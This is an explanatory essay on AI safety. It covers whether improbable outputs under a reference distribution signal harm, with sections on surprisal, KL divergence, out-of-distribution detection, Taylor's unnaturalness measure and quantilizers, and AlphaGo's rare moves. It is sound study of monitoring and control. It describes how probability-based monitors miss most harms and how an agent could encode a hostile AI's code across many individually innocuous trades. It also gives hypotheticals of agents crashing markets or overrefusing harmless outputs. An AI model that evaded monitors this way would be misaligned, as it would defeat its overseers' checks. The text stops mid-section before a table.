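# Low probability and harm: why improbable AI outputs can be good and ordinary ones harmful

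## What probability under a reference distribution measures

In AI safety, a reference distribution is a probability distribution used to judge whether an AI system's output is usual or unusual. Several safety proposals treat an output as suspect if people, or an earlier and better understood system, would seldom have produced it. The reasoning is that people have lived with the usual outputs long enough to know roughly what they lead to, but have no such experience with the unusual ones. Whether this holds depends on how closely rarity is correlated with harm.

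Safety work draws its reference distributions mostly from three sources. The first is human demonstrations, which are records of what people did in a given situation, such as the moves strong Go players chose in a given position. The second is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text and not on preferences or rewards, which gives a probability for every possible continuation of a passage. The third is an earlier policy that developers have tested and trust, where a policy is the rule a system follows in choosing its outputs. Developers compare the new version's outputs with what the old one would have produced.

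Each of these describes how often something occurs in a given context. The Go records show how often players of that strength made that move in that position. The base model estimates how often a continuation follows such a passage in the text it learned from, and the trusted earlier policy's probability is the rate at which that version would give this answer to this prompt. These frequencies depend heavily on context. A scalpel cut across the abdomen, for example, is rare on a pavement but routine in an operating theatre. Only the trusted policy involves anyone's approval, and its developers approved that version as a whole after testing, rather than approving individual outputs in proportion to their probability.

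### Surprisal and KL divergence

The surprisal of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event of probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and an event of probability 1 in 10,000 has about 13.3 bits (or 9.2 nats, with natural logarithms). A language model gives each token in a passage, which is a word or piece of a word, a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the passage, so adding the tokens' surprisals gives the surprisal of the passage.

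KL divergence compares two whole distributions. Write P for the policy under examination and R for the reference:

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(x) · log₂ [ P(x) / R(x) ]

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is the average logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, weighted by how often the policy produces each output. If the reference answers a yes-or-no question "yes" half the time and the policy answers "yes" nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping their roles in this example gives about 0.74 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and its value depends on which distribution supplies the weights.

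KL divergence is an average log ratio, so it can be small even when a policy makes one act much more likely than the reference does. For example, a policy might match the reference except that it performs one act once in 1,000 times instead of once in a million. The act is then a thousand times more likely, but the KL divergence is less than a hundredth of a bit because the act is still rare. The KL penalty, a common term in language-model training, uses this average, while Jessica Taylor's measure of unnaturalness, the subject of the next section, uses the largest ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's.

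### Why the probability of a long text says little

A threshold on the raw probability of a text mostly picks out long texts. A dull 500-token report in which every token had a probability of 0.5 would be easy to predict, because the model gave the right token even odds at each step out of a vocabulary of many thousands. Yet the probability of the whole report is 2 to the power of −500, or roughly 3 in 10¹⁵¹. A bizarre 20-token message in which each token had a probability of 1 in 100 is far more probable, with a surprisal of about 133 bits compared with the report's 500. A threshold set between these two probabilities would flag the report and let the message through.

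The simplest fix is to divide the score by the number of tokens. The report then scores 1 bit per token and the odd message 6.6, so the odd message ranks as more unusual, as it should. But averaging can hide a single improbable word. Adding a one-in-a-million word to the report raises its score only from 1 bit per token to 1.04, yet a single word, such as a "not" or a misplaced digit, can be all that is wrong with a text.

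Another repair is to use the ratio of the text's probabilities under two models. Length then largely cancels out. For example, if both models give the dull report a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, the ratio is 1. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) explains that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the likelihood ratio is the best possible test for telling samples of one distribution from samples of another. The test requires both distributions, but nobody has a distribution of everything unfamiliar. Researchers have used stand-ins, including a model of background statistics and a model that captures only local patterns. A plain likelihood threshold is also a ratio test, with the uniform distribution as the stand-in, which seldom describes what one is worried about well.

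The remaining repair uses typical sets. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails. Yet all heads occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts, while sequences with about ten tails are common because there are so many of them (some 17 trillion with exactly ten). The typical set consists of the sequences whose average surprisal is close to the average for the source, here 0.47 bits per toss. All heads averages 0.15 bits, so the most probable sequence falls outside the set of sequences that normally occur. A typicality test therefore flags outputs that are too predictable as well as outputs that are not predictable enough.

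### When unfamiliar images score higher than familiar ones

An old proposal for making image classifiers safer is to fit a model to the training images and refuse to classify any new image that has too low a density under it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the assumption behind this proposal in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They fitted Glow, a model that can compute the density of an image exactly, to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored held-out CIFAR-10 photographs and images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers that was not in the training data. The average surprisal was 3.464 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 for the house numbers, where a dimension is one colour value of one pixel. Lower surprisal means higher likelihood, so the model gave the unfamiliar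 images the higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, which makes the average gap about 3,300 bits per image.

A model trained on clothing pictures also assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing, and averaging over five separately trained models barely changed the results. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model. Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that the effect arises because the house numbers have about the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less around them. Greying an image also raised its likelihood.

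Later work has mostly developed that thought. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, where OOD stands for "out-of-distribution", build on a decomposition by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Let P be the familiar data, Q the unfamiliar data, M the fitted model and H the entropy, that is, the average surprisal of a distribution's samples under that distribution itself. The average log-likelihood of familiar images minus that of unfamiliar ones equals

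KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P).

If the model fits well, the second term is close to zero. The first is positive, which helps give familiar images the higher probability. But when the unfamiliar images are much simpler than the familiar ones, H(Q) − H(P) is a large negative number and can outweigh the first term. Kim and Yoon cite two papers showing that this reversal can arise even when the model has learned the familiar data perfectly. In their own experiment, they added faint random noise to the images of house numbers, which raised the entropy without making the images more familiar, and detection went from worse than guessing to nearly perfect.

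A second puzzle is that these models never generate images of house numbers, despite assigning them high likelihood. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue that a density becomes a probability only when multiplied by a volume, and simple images occupy very little volume. They illustrate this with two clusters of points. If the stray cluster has a thousandth of the samples but is squeezed in one direction to a ten-thousandth of the main cluster's width, its peak density is ten times the main cluster's. Text has no densities, but the number of strings plays the same role as volume. In the coin example, all heads is the most probable single sequence, but it rarely occurs because there are so many other sequences.

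Nalisnick's follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), therefore tested whether an input lies in the model's typical set. It reports some successes, but also results that vary drastically between models on the same pair of data sets. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) attributes part of the difficulty to typical sets being hard to define beyond simple cases such as independent coin tosses. *Resultant* (2024) still described the fundamental reasons for the failure as unresolved. The entropy account seems to deserve more confidence than this suggests for the classic image pairs, though it explains less when familiar and unfamiliar images are about equally complex.

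The models only had to distinguish images of house numbers from images of things like horses, and raw likelihood got this backwards by scoring the house numbers higher. Safety also requires recognising harm, which is harder and was not part of the test.

### Harm, and the four combinations

An output harms people when it leads to injury, loss or fear, or misleads them. Whether it does so depends on who receives it, what they already know and what they do with it. Suppose a letting agency's assistant writes, "The code for the side door is 4417." This message is useful to the tenant, but it may get her killed if it goes to the former husband she moved there to escape. If he writes in under her name, using the same words she would have used, the prompt and the reply are the same as if she had written, so the reply has the same probability under any given reference distribution. That probability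 depends only on what came before the reply, so it can't reflect what happens afterwards, which largely determines the harm.

So an output can be probable or improbable, and separately it can be harmful or harmless. All four combinations occur:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Probable** | "You're welcome", in reply to thanks | Advice to put butter on a burn, a remedy that many people repeat |
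| **Improbable** | A correct proof along lines nobody had tried | A drug dose with the decimal point one place too far to the right |

People may confuse what is probable with what is good partly because "normal" can suggest both. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe asked 92 people about twenty everyday quantities, with different people giving the average, ideal or normal amount. For daily hours of television, the mean answers were 4.00 for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal amount. For lies told in a week, they were about 24, 3 and 8. The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 70% of the items, so people were mixing frequency with approval. In a later experiment with an invented hunting tool, the researchers could shift what length people called normal by changing which lengths worked best. Knobe (2022), in *The Average Isn’t Normal*, goes further and argues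 that the purely statistical average is the notion that needs explaining, since people ordinarily think with the value-laden one. None of this research was about safety methods, and it is only a guess that their designers make the same mistake, though it would be an easy one to make. Someone who hears that a system's outputs are "normal" pictures the 8 lies a week, but a reference distribution built from what people actually do would reflect the average of 24, if the participants guessed correctly. Language models may also mix the two notions. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) found that their samples shift from what is statistically likely towards an ideal, which is not always the one people hold.

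### What "come apart" means

Neither improbability nor harm implies the other. A single improbable but harmless output shows that improbable outputs are not always harmful, and a single probable but harmful output shows that harmful outputs are not always improbable. The two can still be correlated, even strongly, and harmful outputs may well be more common among improbable outputs than elsewhere. How much such a correlation would help someone catch harmful outputs can be calculated.

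In a hypothetical example, a system produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor flags every output whose probability is below a set threshold, which includes 10% of the harmful outputs and 1% of the harmless ones. Harmful outputs are therefore ten times as likely to be flagged. But the monitor flags 10 harmful outputs and 999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of what it flags is harmful, and it misses the other 90 harmful outputs.

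The flag is useful for choosing which outputs to review first, because about one in a hundred flagged outputs is harmful, compared with one in a thousand overall. It fails as a barrier because it misses most harmful outputs and most of what it flags is harmless, and fixing one of these faults would not fix the other. If the threshold caught 90% of the harmful outputs with the same false alarm rate, only 10 would get through, but still just 8% of flagged outputs would be harmful, because harmless outputs are so much more common. If the false alarm rate instead fell a hundredfold, to 0.01%, half of the flagged outputs would be harmful, but the same 90 harmful outputs would get through.

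## A burrito factory and the measure of unnaturalness

The monitor in the last example evaluated outputs one at a time. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2015, proposed a measure of the whole distribution from which a system draws its outputs, and proved that it limits expected harm. She introduced the measure in *Learning a concept using only positive examples* with a thought experiment about burritos.

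An AI system controls a nanofactory, a machine that can place every atom of an object according to a file. Its owners want burritos, so they give the system files listing the exact arrangement of atoms in some real ones and ask for more that are similar but not necessarily identical. Similarity is a poor guide at this scale. As a commenter on Taylor's post pointed out, the vast majority of arrangements that are closer to one example burrito than any other example is would be toxic, and some would contain self-replicating machines. Ordering the system to avoid nanotechnology would not help much, because the owners would have to define it, including kinds that nobody has invented yet.

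The owners could add examples of bad burritos, but a commenter on the post *Communicating concepts in value learning* argues that a system that had seen millions of acceptable burritos and millions of unacceptable ones would still be likely to fail disastrously, because the examples can't cover most of such a large space. Taylor's approach uses only good examples. From these the system learns a probability distribution over burritos, b, which is the reference distribution. The thought experiment assumes unlimited computing power, so the system can use a variant of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter ones more weight.

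If b is accurate, printing a burrito drawn at random from b should be about as safe as making one in the usual way. But the factory may be unable to print everything b might yield, or its owners may want only high-quality burritos. The obvious method is then to keep drawing from b until a burrito falls in F, the set of permitted burritos. If the only burritos in F contain microscopic machines that run a hostile AI, the system would eventually draw one of these burritos and print it, because Solomonoff induction never gives any arrangement a probability of exactly zero.

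### The measure and its guarantee

Taylor's measure of the danger is how unlikely a natural burrito is to fall in F. If b(F) is the probability that a burrito drawn from b does so, the unnaturalness of the restricted distribution, in bits, is

u = −log₂ b(F).

This is the surprisal of the event "a natural burrito is permissible". If one natural burrito in eight falls in F, u is 3 bits, and ordinary kitchens make permissible burritos all the time. If only one in a billion does, u is about 30 bits, and ordinary kitchens almost never make one.

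A system might use some other distribution f that is not simply b cut down to a set. What matters then is whether f makes any particular burrito much more probable than b does, so the general definition takes the largest ratio over all burritos x:

u = log₂ max [ f(x) / b(x) ].

The two definitions agree. Restricting b to F divides the probability of each burrito in F by b(F), so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. The ratio f(x)/b(x) is then 1/b(F) for every burrito in F, and its logarithm is −log₂ b(F). *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* identifies the general quantity as the Rényi divergence of infinite order, which belongs to the same family of measures as KL divergence.

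The guarantee takes three lines. Let c(x) be the harm that burrito x does, which can be any number from zero upwards. Then

f(x) ≤ 2ᵘ · b(x) for every x, by the definition of u;

f(x) · c(x) ≤ 2ᵘ · b(x) · c(x), because c(x) is not negative;

and adding this up over all burritos gives

expected harm under f ≤ 2ᵘ · expected harm under b.

With 3 bits of unnaturalness, expected harm is at most eight times that of natural burritos. The proof assumes only that c is never negative, so it covers harms nobody has thought of.

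The bound of 2ᵘ can't be lowered without knowing more about the harm, because expected harm rises by exactly that factor if the only harmful burrito is the one whose probability f raises most. This is why Taylor uses the largest ratio and not an average. The earlier policy that made one rare act a thousand times more likely has a tiny KL divergence but about 10 bits of unnaturalness, and if that act is the only harmful one, expected harm rises a thousandfold.

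### Quantilizers

Taylor then designed an agent around the same guarantee. The agent, called a quantilizer, picks at random from the best fraction q of actions drawn from a reference distribution, instead of taking the best action. Suppose the reference gives equal probability to 1,000 strategies that human traders might use on the stock market, and q is 0.01. The agent ranks the strategies by expected profit and picks one of the top ten at random. This raises the probability of each of those ten from 1/1,000 to 1/10, a factor of 100, or 1/q.

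In general, a quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action above its cut-off by 1/q, gives the rest zero, and adjusts the probability at the cut-off so that the total is 1. Its unnaturalness is therefore log₂(1/q), or 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's workshop paper of 2016 on quantilizers, states the result as a limit on expected harm. Picking from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as following the reference, and picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

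Profit doesn't measure everything that matters, so an agent that maximises it might crash the market without regard for anyone else. If few human traders would attempt this, the quantilizer will seldom do it, even when it is profitable.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under the same limit. If no action x may become more than 1/q times as probable as its reference probability b(x), then its probability has a ceiling of b(x)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score by taking the best action up to its ceiling, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the theorem rules out some compromises, such as adding points for human-like behaviour to an agent's score and then having it take the single best action. Where actions form a continuum, such as steering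 angles, any single action has a reference probability of zero, so the guarantee sets no limit on the hidden loss.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The inequality sets only an upper limit on expected harm. Suppose a new recipe makes some burritos 2⁴⁰ times as probable as they are under b. Its unnaturalness is then at least 40 bits, so the inequality guarantees, at best, that expected harm stays below about a trillion times that of ordinary burritos. It would still hold if the new burritos were harmless. Low probability under the reference therefore removes an assurance of safety, but it doesn't show that the output is harmful.

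Even when unnaturalness is low, the assurance depends on how safe the reference is. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer can make a harm at most 100 times as likely as it is under the reference. If the reference produces the harm once in a million times, the limit is one in 10,000. If the reference produces it 5% of the time, the limit is 100 × 0.05 = 5, which is no restriction because a probability can't exceed 1. A quantilizer's guarantee limits the probability of a harm only if the reference produces that harm less often than q.

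This can actually happen if the harmful 5% of actions are also the ones that score best. The top 1% then consists entirely of harmful actions, and the quantilizer does harm every time, where the reference did it one time in twenty. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) finds a similar dependence in another setting. Its agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with a high observed reward and stays there. Some states are corrupt, meaning that their observed reward is false. The agent's average regret, or how far it falls short of the best it could have done, gets close to zero when corrupt states are a small fraction of the whole.

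The guarantee also limits expected harm without accounting for lost benefit. In Taylor's example of the butterfly effect, making one burrito could, through a long chain of accidents, change history for better or worse. Suppose half of all natural burritos eventually do 1,000 units of good and the other half do 1,000 units of harm, so the average effect is zero. One bit of unnaturalness is enough to remove the good half. Expected harm then rises from 500 to 1,000, which the inequality allows, but the net effect falls from zero to −1,000. Carey's version of the theorem states explicitly that the quantilizer's guarantee requires a limit on how much good an action can do beyond what the agent's score measures. If unmeasured effects have no limit in either direction, the guarantee holds only for an agent that imitates the reference exactly.

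Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score given to the agent differed from the one that counted. In a driving task, the agent got credit for being far to the right, but the real goal was to reach the finish quickly. In a hopping task, it got credit for leaning forward, but the real goal was to move forward and stay up. In pinball, it got the ordinary game score, but trapping the ball between two bumpers, a known trick for collecting points, counted against it. The quantilizers did better than agents that simply maximised the given score in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of human players, they did substantially better in hopping, with q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two. The theorem applied only to pinball. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true of the maximisers but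 not of imitation.

### New methods and long runs

Taylor herself raised one of the main objections to her measure. Any new method of making burritos will produce burritos that the old methods were unlikely to produce, and many of these are likely to be harmless. For example, a different griddle leaves a different pattern of browning, which at the level of atoms may be enough to make the burrito very improbable under b. A system that must keep its unnaturalness low could end up able to print only near-copies of natural burritos. Taylor saw no clear solution. Someone would have to decide which departures from the natural distribution are safe, and b contains no information about that. The decision requires an evaluator, which is whatever judges an output's worth or harm separately from its probability.

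*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives a simpler example of the same problem. A person and an AI system can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the system can't solve them the way the person does. When it tries to imitate the person, it usually fills in the grid incorrectly. A quantilizer that uses this imitation as its reference is therefore unlikely to solve the puzzle, even though a correct solution is harmless and anyone can check it in a minute or two.

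A limit on each output can also be too loose when there are many outputs, because unnaturalness adds up over independent draws. A thousand burritos at 1 bit each come to 1,000 bits. Taylor worried that a large number of burritos from f would reveal most of what f is, and that f could contain a dangerous message that no single burrito carries. In a starker example she gave later, a trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the reference does each with a probability of one half. Another computer records the trades as zeros and ones, and after a million of them it runs the record as a program. An agent that chooses its trades to spell out the code of a hostile AI makes each trade only twice as probable as the reference does, which is 1 bit of unnaturalness, but the whole sequence has a million bits.

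Applying the limit to the whole sequence restores the guarantee but makes the paralysis worse. To stay within 6.6 bits over a thousand independent burritos, the system could use only 0.0066 bits on each. Taylor suggested limiting the unnaturalness of the process that chooses f, to keep the system from picking a peculiar f. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential decisions, and gives an algorithm that computes a quantilal policy in polynomial time. Its guarantee still depends on a reference distribution with low expected cost.

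One commenter on Taylor's post suggested making burritos with low information content relative to good recipes, since a fancy burrito seems much simpler to describe than one full of nanomachines. The reply was that most of the information in a burrito concerns the random positions and motions of its atoms, so this rule would select small, cold, crystalline burritos. (The most probable sequence of coin tosses was atypical for a similar reason.) The person who replied proposed limiting the complexity of f relative to b instead. If b is a program that generates burritos, a short edit would have to be enough to turn b into f.

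This seems to help with the paralysis problem. A new griddle might need only a short edit even though it changes every burrito, while the design of a self-replicating machine would need a long one. But a short edit can also be lethal, for example by replacing an ingredient with a poison, so the limit would at best prevent only dangers that require a lot of design.

### The radioactive burrito

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong, who was also working on how to control advanced AI, answered Taylor with a counterexample. A distant gamma-ray burst has sprayed the Earth with radiation and raised the level of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, throughout the food chain. All the example burritos date from this period, so the system learns high radioactivity as a feature of burritos. By the time the factory starts work, the excess has faded. No burrito that it can make now matches b, and Armstrong puts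 the unnaturalness of the feasible set at infinity. (With Solomonoff induction, which gives nothing a probability of zero, it would merely be enormous.)

The owners then try to lower the unnaturalness by allowing more designs. The example burritos came wrapped in foil, and bits of foil sometimes got into the food, so b allows some variation in metal content. The larger set happens to include burritos stuffed with tiny machines that filter out ordinary carbon-12 atoms, which restores the proportion of carbon-14 found in the examples. Adding these burritos lowers the set's unnaturalness because their radioactivity is right and b allows for their odd amount of metal.

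Suppose that ordinary burritos have a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ under b and machine-filled ones 2⁻⁶⁰. Allowing the machines lowers the set's unnaturalness from 200 bits to 60, and a system that draws from b within the larger set will print a machine-filled burrito practically every time. This doesn't contradict Taylor's theorem, since 60 bits is far too many for a useful guarantee and an owner who allowed at most 10 would reject both sets. But the example shows that the measure can't be used to compare options, because the more dangerous set gets the better score.

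The fault behind Armstrong's story is common, though he called the story itself contrived. Examples often share accidental features that come from when or where people collected them. If ordinary methods no longer reproduce those features but heavy engineering can, the measure will favour the engineering.

### Conservative concepts

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, approaches the burrito problem without probabilities. A conservative concept is a simple rule that fits the examples and includes as little else as possible. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "Odd numbers" fits, but it also includes −1 and 9 to the power of 999. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is narrower, and "primes from 3 to 19" is narrower still. A list of the four examples would be the narrowest, but it isn't a simple rule and would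 never include a fifth number.

A system that learns the simplest rule separating good burritos from bad ones excludes only the dangers in its examples. After an example with botulinum toxin it may still accept ricin, and after examples of both it may still accept radioactive iodine. A rule that accepts only burritos very similar to the good ones could exclude all three poisons even if nobody had thought of them, because none of the good burritos contained any. The rule has to describe the burritos themselves rather than pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

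The drawback is again that the system refuses harmless things. If the person had "odd numbers" in mind, the rule about primes wrongly excludes 9 and 15. Arbital offers a partial solution for plans. A conservative planner would rather buy ingredients and cook them than build a burrito with nanomachines. But if, for example, the nanomachines had fewer side effects, the system could flag that step as unusual and ask a person to check it before going ahead. The system would use improbability to select steps for review and leave the person to judge their safety, which is roughly the division of labour needed to meet Taylor's objection.

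It works only if the person can tell whether a burrito built by nanomachines is safe to eat, and Arbital concedes that the usual problems with relying on a user's checks apply. A powerful search might also find the one dangerous item inside a narrow boundary. A narrow rule drawn around Armstrong's examples could well include their radioactivity, so conservatism doesn't protect against a bias that every example shares.

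### Power against safety

One advantage of quantilizers is that existing models can approximate them. According to a commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to the idea, one can draw samples from a language model considered safe, use them to estimate what score marks the top fraction q, and then discard every sample that scores below it. With q = 0.01, this takes about 100 samples for each output kept. It is less clear how to train a quantilizer directly, which someone replying in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls an open problem.

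*Quantilizers and Generative Models* doubts that quantilizing gains much. Its reference is a model trained on human text and prompted with the question of how a good and capable person would carry out some task. A single draw from this model is roughly as safe and as capable as such a person, so it is very unlikely to take over the world and also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Drawing many times and keeping the best output makes solving quantum chemistry more likely, but it weakens the guarantee against a takeover. If the model would solve the chemistry problem once in a billion attempts, q has to be about one in a billion for the quantilizer to solve it reliably. The guarantee then allows any harm to become up to a billion times as probable, so it excludes only harms that the model would cause far less often than once in a billion attempts.

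That is correct about the guarantee, but actual harm need not rise with it. A billion attempts at a chemistry problem, scored by whether the answer is right, might produce only harmless chemistry. They might also produce the danger described in the post, text in the voice of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant and well-meaning scientist. The outcome depends on what else in the reference scores well, which q doesn't determine. One commenter on the post expected the trade-off between filtering and safety not to matter much in practice, and thought the bigger problem was that the training distribution might not be safe to begin with. Even a single draw could be in the voice of someone who wrongly believes he is good.

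## AlphaGo's move 37 and Lee Sedol's move 78

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. In Seoul in March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one. The match is remembered largely for two moves, one by AlphaGo and one by Lee.

AlphaGo played move 37 in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. Playing Black, it put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. Go players call this a shoulder hit and usually play it one line lower, because pressing from the fifth line lets the opponent take solid territory along the side. DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. He writes that about a hundred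 moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

Lee played move 78 in the fourth game, after losing the first three. Playing White in a position that favoured AlphaGo, he wedged a stone between black stones near the centre. AlphaGo answered with a mistake and later resigned. In American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016), the commentator Michael Redmond calls the move "really brilliant" and credits it with the win.

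After the match, Google announced that a human player would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing move 37, and the same chance of choosing move 78. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page still gives both figures. A monitor that scored moves by surprisal would therefore have given both moves the same score, about 13.3 bits.

### Where the 1 in 10,000 comes from

Almost certainly, nobody had reached the position before move 37 in an earlier game, so nobody could have counted how often people play that move there. Shin, Kim and colleagues examined professional games from 1950 to 2021 in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, and found that 99% of openings had departed from every earlier game by move 21. A probability for move 37 or move 78 therefore has to come from a model that generalises from similar positions. Google said in its announcement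 only that the figure is "based on our data", but the likely source is AlphaGo's policy network, which is a model of this kind.

Silver, Huang and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, explain how they trained the network, which takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. They used about 28 million positions from games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server. Each training step adjusted the network to raise the probability of the move the player had chosen. On positions held back from training, the network's first choice matched the player's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. The paper describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The version that played in Seoul may have differed in its details.

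If the figure came from such a network, "a human" means someone like the players in the training data, who held ranks of 6 to 9 dan on KGS. Lee Sedol, with time to think, presumably had a better chance of finding move 78 than the figure suggests. The network's very small probabilities may also be inaccurate, even if it matches the player's move 57% of the time.

Even if the figure is accurate, moves this improbable needn't be rare as a group. A Go position has about 250 legal moves. If 200 of them each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, their combined probability is 2%, so a game of 150 moves would include about three such moves, most of them presumably mistakes.

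### How the search reaches a rare move

AlphaGo didn't choose its moves by sampling from the policy network. It used the network's probabilities to decide which moves to investigate first. On each turn it ran a large number of simulations, each of which followed a line of play forward from the current position. At every step of a simulation it took the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

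P(a) is the prior, the probability that the policy network assigns to move a. N is the number of simulations that have passed through this position, n(a) is the number of those that tried a, and c is a constant. Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions reached by the simulations that tried a. Each evaluation combined the output of a value network, which predicts the winner from a position, with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game.

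The second term is a bonus for moves that people are likely to play. It shrinks as a move gets more trials, so the search relies more and more on the evaluations. For an untried move, the bonus keeps growing with √N, so the search will eventually try any move with a prior above zero.

An example with invented numbers shows how long that can take. Suppose a common move has a prior of 0.3 and a 0.55 chance of winning, while a rare one has a prior of 0.0001 and a 0.60 chance. All other moves are worth 0.50, the search provisionally assigns 0.50 to any move it hasn't tried, and c is 1. The search first tries the rare move when that move's bonus, 0.0001 · √N, slightly exceeds the 0.05 gap between its provisional value and the common move's value, which takes about 256,000 simulations. With a prior of 0.01, it would take only a couple of hundred.

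Once the search has tried the rare move and found it worth 0.60, nearly every later simulation goes to it. After roughly another 256,000 it has had more trials than the common move, and AlphaGo plays the move with the most trials. If the first trial had returned 0.40 instead, the search would have gone back to the common move and left the rare one alone until about nine million simulations had passed. A low prior delays a move without forbidding it, though the delay can outlast the time on the clock. (AlphaGo also rescaled the network's probabilities before using them, so the prior for move 37 may not have been exactly 1 in 10,000.)

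DeepMind had a stronger policy network, which it had trained further by having it play against earlier versions of itself. This network won more than 80% of its games against the one that imitated people, but the imitating network gave better priors for guiding AlphaGo's search. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a diverse range of promising moves, while training to win concentrates on the single best one. The separate value network, however, evaluated positions better when it was trained on the stronger network's games.

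Unlike the owners of the burrito factory, AlphaGo had a simulator where it could try rare moves using only computing time. The rules of Go determine who has won a finished game.

### What a KL penalty would have done

Suppose AlphaGo had instead chosen its policy to maximise the average value of its moves minus λ times the KL divergence from the human reference, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, give the solution to this problem. The probability of each move is proportional to

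P(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ).

With the same invented numbers, the ratio of the rare move's probability to the common one's is

(0.0001 / 0.3) · exp((0.60 − 0.55) / λ).

The two moves are equally likely when exp(0.05/λ) equals 3,000, so λ is 0.05/ln(3,000), or about 0.006. With λ at 0.05, the program would play the better, rarer move once for every 1,100 times it played the common one, and with λ at 0.01, once for every 20. The rare move becomes nearly certain, at roughly 90 to 1, only when λ falls to about 0.004.

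Comparing the divergences gives the same threshold. Always playing the rare move gives a divergence of 9.2 nats, and always playing the common one gives 1.2. The rare move adds 8 nats of divergence and 0.05 in value, so it is the better choice only if the penalty weight λ is below 0.05/8. If the rare move's value were 0.90, the threshold would rise to about 0.04.

Grill and colleagues also show that AlphaGo-style search approximately solves a similar problem, but with the KL divergence reversed. The usual penalty is heavy when a policy often makes moves that the reference rarely makes. The reversed penalty is heavy when the policy neglects moves that the reference often makes, and it leaves more room for rare ones. In the example, the rare move draws level under the reversed penalty when λ is about 0.05, roughly eight times the earlier figure. The search's λ also shrinks roughly in proportion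 to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so the evaluations eventually outweigh the prior, whereas a fixed penalty keeps its full weight no matter how many simulations support the move.

Setting λ low enough to allow such moves would also allow other improbable ones. Making a 1-in-10,000 move certain multiplies its probability by 10,000. Nobody knows in advance which improbable moves will be good, so a general limit has to allow that factor for every action. Taylor's bound on expected harm then rises to 10,000 times the expected harm under the reference. With a limit of 100, the program could play a move like 37 in at most one out of a hundred such positions.

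Only the value estimates, not the limit or the penalty, distinguish the good improbable move from the bad ones. If the evaluator overrates a blunder with the same prior, also giving it 0.60, the blunder is accepted at the same λ as the good move.

### Programs that stay close to human play

A program that searches for good moves while staying moderately close to human play can be stronger than one that only imitates humans. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) took networks trained only to predict human moves and added a search like AlphaGo's, using the networks' predictions as the prior. They trained their Go network on about 73,000 professional games played up to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. For chess they used Maia, a set of existing networks that imitate online players at particular ratings.

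The search ran only 50 simulations per move. The researchers varied the constant c, which sets how closely the search follows the human prior. The table gives the share of human moves that each version predicted correctly and the share of games it won against the same network without search. The chess results are for players rated 1900 to 1999.

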